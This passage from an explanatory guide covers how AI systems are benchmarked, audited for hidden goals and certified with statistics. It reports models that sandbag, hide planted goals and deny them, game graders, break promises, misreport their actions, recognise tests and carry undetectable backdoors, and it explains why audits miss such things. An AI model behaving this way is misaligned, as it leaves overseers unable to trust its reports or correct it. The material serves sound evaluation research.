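σ(α*_b*[C*ₘ* − D*_b*]), where σ(*x*) is again 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to match the observed scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, provided there is enough overlap. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

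The slope determines how much a few points matter on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A gap of *d* points multiplies the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by e^(α*d*). Five points multiply it by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. The most capable models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points equal about four months of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

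Small gaps between scores can be noise. On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 155.9 (90% interval 153.2 to 157.9) and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7). The intervals don't overlap, so Opus 5 is very probably more capable. In November, Epoch AI adopted a method for estimating such probabilities directly. With it, Epoch AI estimates a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 has since set the record at 174, five points above Astra.

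The choice of statistical method also affects the scores. The new Bayesian method for Epoch's ECI can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) observes in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index is sensitive to the choice of replacement value.

A single number also hides differences between skills, as Ho and his co-authors acknowledge. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. In Lee's analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company with a coding agent should care more about the software score. The overall index is a particularly poor basis for an inability argument, because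 a specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field, and an agent that sandbags on the benchmarks will also have a low ECI.

### Best performance and reliable performance

An agent's best performance can be very different from what it achieves every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran each question several times on 18 models.

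The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% on a measure that allowed retries. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants of a question correctly on all four tries. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, so the errors must cluster on certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

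These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The researchers also left out tasks that involve tools or many steps, where consistency matters at least as much.

The company needs both kinds of measurement. To estimate the harm the agent could do, it should look at the agent's best performance over many attempts, since one successful attack may be enough. To decide whether to rely on the agent for ownership checks, it should look at how often the agent gets them all right.

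Unreliability also makes a bad goal harder to spot. A model that contributes to research mathematics but miscounts coffee mugs might appear to be sandbagging, although failures of this kind are common among leading models. If an agent that is trying to write secure programs forgets the ownership check in 3% of them, it has a 95% chance of leaving it out at least once in a hundred programs. The company therefore can't infer a motive from a single missing check. It would have to test whether the agent leaves out the check more often when it expects nobody to look.

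## Testing behaviour for hidden goals

The company can test whether its coding agent skips ownership checks when nobody is likely to look, but only because it already suspects that fault. An agent that learned from another AI may have a goal that nobody has thought of. Looking for such a goal requires an alignment audit, which is an open-ended search for unwanted goals or behaviour in a model.

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and counts the right answers. The results are easy to compare, but they cover only the faults that the benchmark's writers had in mind. An auditor has no fixed list of questions and can follow up odd behaviour from one conversation in the next. The auditor then describes particular behaviours and includes the transcripts that show them. Anthropic carried out such an audit before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found that audits take up a great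 deal of researchers' time and that it is hard to tell whether an audit has caught everything. To save time, Anthropic began to have AI systems do the auditing.

### An automated audit, step by step

Petri is a free auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model questions the target model, and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral.

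A person starts an audit by writing a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. The company might ask the auditor to find out whether the coding agent weakens security to meet a deadline. The auditor then invents a scenario, writes the target's system prompt and makes up tools for the target to use. Here the auditor might play a project manager at a clinic who wants the results page online by noon. If the target uses a tool to run the clinic's software tests, the auditor writes a plausible output and sends it back without any tests being run.

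The auditor chooses each move based on the target's last reply. If the agent adds the ownership check, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try again with a test that fails because of the check. It can also write the first few words of the agent's reply and see how the agent continues (prefilling). The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that average scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on how many seeds give a model any opportunity to misbehave.

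Changing one detail of a scenario can be more informative than the original result. In an Anthropic pilot with 14 models, several tried to expose wrongdoing on their own initiative after finding evidence of it in a fictional company's files. Some still tried when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, which weakens the case that they had a goal of preventing harm. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar kind of story.

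*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares Petri audits of coding agents in which the auditor had different resources, and reports that these resources can affect the findings.

### Practising on planted goals

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the auditor may have missed one. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular unwanted goal and see whether auditors who don't know the goal can find it. They call the trained model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

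In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, by exploiting that system's mistakes. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) followed the same three stages to build a similar model. They first trained a Llama model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to deny doing so. The model also exploited five biases left out of the second stage, which is good evidence that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

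In the original game, the three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found its goal, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. Questioning did no better with the replica, which almost never acknowledged its goal after its final stage of training, even when the questioner already knew what the goal was.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. An agent with tools for chat, interpretability and searching the training data found the goal in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop them. Interpretability and searching the training data were key to finding the goal. A company that cannot interpret its agent's internals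 could still search the agent's training data, if it has kept a copy.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single game can't show whether an auditing tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattery and a secret loyalty to one country. The researchers planted each one with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. To discourage confessions, one method had the model imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the other also penalised answers that did.

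The auditor was a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, which could always chat with the target and had at most one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Many texts for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
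| Many conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the first words supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box, and in each, another model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

One model with a planted bias gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. When the agent could use this method, it found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models that had the weaker training against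 confessing.

White-box tools were less effective overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them. This is compatible with the earlier game, since the AuditBench agent could not search the training data, and some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation.

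The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The company's agent learned from sample programs and rewards, which are more like demonstrations than documents, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

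The agent also overlooked evidence it had, because coming up with the right suspicion is harder than confirming it. One planted model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing programs that just returned the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

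### Making two goals disagree

When the company suspects a particular goal, it can build a test in which that goal and the intended one would lead the AI to write different programs. A simple test would state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote the code the user preferred because it noticed the contrast.

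The researchers, at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed before the test. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, and never showed an AI acting on that information, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

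Both copies then wrote programs for the same tasks. If R is the share of programs that use the compact form, the measurement is

R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents have to describe both the grader and the users, because a model that cares only about users might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. This happened in early trials.

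They mostly report the gap in log-odds, where the odds are the share of programs with the feature divided by the share without it. This keeps the measure from shrinking when a model already uses a feature nearly always or nearly never. A rise from 90% to 99% is only nine percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 11, as much as a rise from 50% to about 92%.

To validate the method, Højmark and his co-authors trained three models, one to serve the grader, one to serve users and one to serve OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to serve users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's leaning towards the grader.

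They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's preference for the grader over other parties grew during the run, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

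| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies shows that the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Someone who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the snapshot was fairly honest.

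The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for one, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

The result for o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment, so when it finds no gap, the model may be indifferent to the grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. Training on the documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs, so the copies tested may not behave as the original model would.

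### The same test for the coding agent

The company could ask the coding agent's creator to make two copies of it. In the first copy's documents, the grader deducts points for ownership checks as needless code, but the company wants one on every page. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards the checks, but the company considers them unnecessary because another system controls access. Both copies then build a results page from a request that mentions neither the grader's preference nor the company's.

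An agent that follows the company will write the check in the first case and leave it out in the second, while an agent that follows the grader will do the opposite. If 20 of 100 programs from the first case contain the check and 85 of 100 from the second do, the gap is 65 points in the grader's favour.

A gap near zero is harder to interpret. An agent that cares about security regardless of what anyone wants would write the check in both cases, but so would one with a fixed habit or one that had ignored the documents. The company can repeat the test with a choice that doesn't affect security, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. If the agent changes its quotation marks to suit one party but always writes the check, the documents probably affected it, and it probably has some other reason for writing the check.

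This test alters the agent's weights, so it isn't purely behavioural, but nobody has to interpret them. It can't rule out the reversed goals that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. For example, the agent could be trying to displease the grader and always failing.

### When the agent recognises a test

A clean audit is reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way outside audits. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which some models said they suspected they were being tested 17% to 21% of the time.

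Counting how often a model mentions being tested is the simplest way to measure evaluation awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model did this in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Beam's developers acknowledge. The count is even less useful for an agent whose reasoning nobody can read.

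Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The newest model from each of the three large developers did better than its predecessors.

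Researchers can also ask the target model to compare a transcript of one of its audits with one of real use and choose the more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. Ahlqvist's group found that GPT-5.5 chose the Petri audit only 1% of the time, even though it hardly ever mentioned during audits that it might be in a test.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six models with public weights. The models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but this signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a model would mention a test.

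Suppose the company runs 200 audits, and its agent recognises 95% of them and behaves well whenever it does. Only ten audits then show how the agent behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the company doesn't know which ten. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

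Awareness of being tested can also distort a bad result, because a model might do something harmful after working out that a simulation has no victims. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests while working, or act on the thought if it does. Ahlqvist and his co-authors think current models rarely seem to game their evaluations, but they still regard realistic tests as important for anyone worried that a model might.

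### More realistic tests and replays of real use

Some of the signs that reveal a test are easy to remove. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote many of the seeds and added a model that sends implausible moves back to the auditor before the target sees them. These changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%. But they also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets missed them. A good result can therefore mean that the model did not detect the opportunity to misbehave.

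The auditor can use real materials when testing coding agents. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The target then judged the audit more realistic than real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, and the target's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Dish, an add-on described by Meridian Labs, runs the target inside the software that normally surrounds it. The company could do the same with the clinic's own code.

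Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each move. A copy of the target criticised the drafts and picked the most realistic one. The table shows how often the target judged the audit more realistic than real use.

| Target | Ordinary Petri | With criticism from a copy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
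| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models could still usually pick out the audit, but the more realistic audits found different faults. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests buried in routine work, though it had refused such requests when the auditor made the harm obvious. Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it had not done. GPT-5.5 behaved better, partly because the new audits no longer contained the contrived crises in which it had taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Unrealistic tests can therefore hide some faults and exaggerate others.

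The researchers also tried spending a similar amount of computing on more attempts instead. This turned up more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. The company could reasonably use many crude audits to look for faults and realistic ones to check a clean result.

Some signs that a situation is a test are part of what the auditor wants to test. For example, to find out whether an agent would abuse access to every patient's records, the auditor has to offer that access, and the agent may find the offer suspicious however well the auditor presents it.

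Researchers can replay real use instead of inventing a scenario. In the method Li and colleagues describe, they take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. But the rest of the conversation still comes from another model, whose style affects how real the conversation looks. Li's group found that this effect remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. The company could replay old requests from the clinic, but these would contain only temptations that have already arisen. If the agent did something new, someone would have to simulate the consequences.

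### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own. The auditors know there is something to find, and training a model on one narrow topic can leave traces inside it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines such traces in 33 models trained this way. The traces mainly help white-box methods, but AuditBench shows that black-box auditors also benefit from artificial training, since its best tool did far better on models trained on documents. A goal that emerged gradually over a long training run might affect the model in more scattered ways.

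In other ways, planted goals might be harder to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and their co-authors trained their models not to confess, whereas an ordinary agent might describe an unwanted habit when asked. Some planted behaviours are also weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour, meaning that they showed it on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out and much more often than the original model did.

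Planting a goal can damage the model, which may also make an audit harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' original developers had trained some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave an auditor no explanation. Wang and colleagues retrained these models with a gentler method. One interpretability tool improved most at recovering the rule in the models that had regained the most general ability.

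These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger for a model like the company's agent. AuditBench's success rates are useful for comparing auditing tools, but they don't give the probability of catching a goal that arose by accident. The o3 experiment is more relevant to the company's problem, because nobody planted that model's preference for its grader. But for the same reason, the researchers had no known answer to check their measurement against.

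## What passing the tests can and cannot prove

The coding agent has now passed its audits, and the company has to decide whether to let it build the clinic's website. The case for doing so is a short argument:

1. The agent behaved well in N tests.
2. The tests resemble the work it will do for the clinic.
3. The agent doesn't act differently when the consequences are real.
4. Therefore it will behave well for the clinic.

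How much the first premise supports the conclusion depends on the size of N, the quality of the grading and the variety of the tests. The other two premises concern situations that the company hasn't observed, so more tests of the same kind do little to support them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out similar conditions and argues that safety tests are informative within limits that a developer can calculate before testing.

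### What a clean record shows

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails a test, for example by leaving out an ownership check. If the tests are independent, it passes all N of them with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, the company can rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate it can't rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05.

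Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/N.

After 3,000 clean tests, the company can say the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, it needs 3 million clean tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 tests for a bound of 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

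A clean test record doesn't guarantee an equally long clean record in use. Over another 3,000 tasks at the clinic, an agent whose failure rate is at the bound would fail three on average and have a 95% chance of failing at least one.

Software engineers met this problem well before language models. At NASA, Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the standard statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing. AI developers have one advantage in that they can run many copies of the agent at once. At ten minutes a test, 3 million tests would take a single copy 57 years but a thousand copies only three weeks. Somebody would still have to produce 3 million different tests and grade the results.

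The company also sees only the failures that its grader catches. If the grader catches a share *d* of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after N clean tests rises from 3/N to 3/(*d*N). Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. With a grader that catches a third of failures, 3,000 clean tests show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 333.

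The tests may not be independent either. If the auditor writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one a hundred times, and the agent treats all the rewordings of a scenario alike, the company has effectively run only 30 tests. It can then say only that the agent fails in fewer than about 1 in 10 scenarios.

Kaur approaches the same problem by asking how far a clean record should change someone's mind. The company might start by thinking it equally likely that an agent fails at a certain rate and that it fails half as often. The following results, derived from Kaur's figures, are for 520 clean tests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench.

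| Higher of the two failure rates | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |

The benchmark provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. In the last row, a single failure would be much more informative than the clean record, because it would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 66%.

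Fewer tests can suffice if each one better distinguishes safe agents from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an unsafe agent would fail a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Passing it once is then as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the failure rate in question is 1 in 1,000. If an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe agents, its failure against this agent is no evidence either way, however high its usual success rate.

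Audits for hidden goals don't yet come close to that standard. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the auditor found the planted behaviour 22% of the time. If the same rate applied to the company's agent and the auditor never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the company's estimate of the chance that the agent has a hidden goal from 50% to 44%.

### Estimating a failure without waiting for it

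If the agent fails once in 10,000 attempts, running it until it fails takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate from far fewer attempts by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate for that change.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this method to harmful answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by recording its average internal activity on safe examples and on unsafe ones, then adding the difference between the two while the model is writing. They draw answers from this unsafe version, and a judge marks the harmful ones. Each harmful answer *x* counts as P(*x*)/Q(*x*), where P(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write it and Q(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Harmless answers count as zero. The average is an unbiased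 estimate of how often the original model gives a harmful answer.

Suppose half the answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 250 harmful ones, which count as 1/5,000 each, and the estimate is

250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500 = 1/10,000.

Angell and his co-authors could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They also found that rare failures are widespread in models that look safe. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

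The company could use this method without interpreting the agent's internals, but it would need the weights and examples of the failure. It therefore helps with missing ownership checks, which the company already suspects, but not with a goal nobody has thought of. The judge can also make mistakes, and the researchers warn that a capable misaligned system might do harm that the judge doesn't notice.

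Importance sampling also has to produce the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used much smaller models and looked for rare inputs instead of rare answers. They note that importance sampling will probably fail if nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. They also tried extrapolating from the model's activity on ordinary inputs, which doesn't require such an input. This was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

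A company without access to the weights could use RARETRAP, a method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

1. Generate 1,000 prompts. Each comes from a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of another language model.
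2. Send the prompts to the model under test and score how severe each response is, for instance by its length.
3. Keep the most severe tenth, and make the lowest score among them the new threshold.
4. Build the group back up to 1,000 by making small random changes to the numbers behind the surviving prompts, and accept only changes whose responses still meet the threshold.
5. Repeat the last three steps until enough responses reach the target.

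Let F be the target event, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be the events of meeting each successive threshold. Anything that reaches the target has also met every threshold, so

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁),

where *m* − 1 is the number of thresholds below the target. Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample, even when the product is tiny.

RARETRAP estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, would write a response of at least 20,000 tokens. About a tenth of each group passed the successive thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with that many would have produced only about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 queries. In four comparisons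 on other models, the average of several RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling, but the researchers haven't validated the method for much rarer events.

RARETRAP has measured runaway length and repetition, failures that come in degrees. A response of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, so the method can work from milder failures towards worse ones. If a scheming agent writes flawless programs until it sees an opportunity to carry out its scheme, the method has no partial failures to work from.

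The prompts are artificial too, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the first ones sent to Sonnet 4.6. Replacing the language model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

### When the tests are unlike real use

Even an exact failure rate applies only to the mix of tasks it was measured on. If the agent always omits the ownership check from download links, and 1 in 1,000 tests includes such a link, its failure rate in the tests is 1 in 1,000 and it has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. But if the clinic asks for a download link in 1 of every 10 tasks, the agent's failure rate there is 1 in 10.

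More generally, if no kind of task is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests. Here *k* is 100, so the company's bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10. If the clinic asks for something that never appears in the tests, no such *k* exists and the tests give no bound. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that the certificates depend on assumptions about how test results carry over to real use, and that audits do not test these assumptions.

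Small differences between tasks can greatly change how a model responds. Angell's group had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick anyone, and some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, one rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. Even if two requests mean the same thing to a person, the company can't assume they are the same kind of task for the AI.

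The obvious remedy is to draw the tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. As in the replays that Li and colleagues describe, the new model wrote its own reply at the end of a real conversation. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample was representative, OpenAI could use the share of bad replies directly as a forecast of the rate after release, and later compare it with the actual rate.

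When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. In the categories where the researchers could compare the two methods, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test prompts. Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model, partly because many of them hadn't changed much.

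The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation's software and the live product. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering may fix much of the problem.

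The simulation also looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Replaying work like the coding agent's is harder, because the agent runs commands and reads files that may have changed since. In a separate experiment on coding by OpenAI's own staff, another model simulated the tools, using copies of the original code and records of earlier commands. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulations for the real thing 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

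When checking for misaligned actions such as deceiving the user, the grader normally read the model's reasoning. The researchers repeated the test on public conversations without showing the grader that reasoning. The average forecast error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result is mildly encouraging for a company whose agent's reasoning is opaque, although it applies to kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew how to recognise.

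A simulation, too, is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, which is importance sampling again. But they concede that this may not be enough if a new model has abilities that people never tried to use in the old conversations.

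### Triggers that no test will find

The third premise fails if the agent behaves differently when it believes the situation is real. If it recognises 95% of the company's 3,000 tests and behaves well in those regardless of its goals, only 150 tests still count as evidence, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. Kaur similarly argues that if the agent chooses one policy for everything it takes to be a test, thousands of results can't contain more information about the agent than that single choice.

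The agent might also react to something more specific than being tested, such as one clinic's name. A backdoor is a hidden trigger of this kind, planted deliberately by someone who controls the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so well that no efficient test will find it, under standard cryptographic assumptions. For some training methods, this holds even if the tester has the weights and all the training data.

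This result is serious for anyone who relies on an untrusted creator, because no amount of testing afterwards can replace control over the training. But it concerns what a malicious trainer can do, and doesn't show that undetectable triggers arise by accident or that any existing language model contains one. Other defences are also still possible. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them first. When the tester has the weights and the data, the trainer has to tamper with the random numbers used in training to hide a backdoor, and the company could supply those numbers itself.

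### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Instead of testing the agent, the company might hope to run a program that reads the agent's code and weights and reports whether the agent will always behave well. Rice's theorem says that if some programs have a certain property of what programs do and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program has it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply this to AI and show that no verifier can determine, for every possible AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given standard.

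Because the theorem is about arbitrary systems, it still allows people to verify one particular system. It also allows a verifier that answers "don't know" in difficult cases. Melo and colleagues recommend that developers restrict the class of systems they build, starting with components that provably meet the standard and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, considers systems that always finish and take inputs of a fixed size. Trying every input would verify such a system, but even a 1,000-bit input (about 125 characters) has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values, far too many to test. A design that needs less computation passes each output through a judge program and substitutes a harmless output whenever the judge rejects one, so the system provably satisfies its judge.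 But the only judge available for the coding agent is the creator's set of checks, and the company worries that those checks accept insecure programs.

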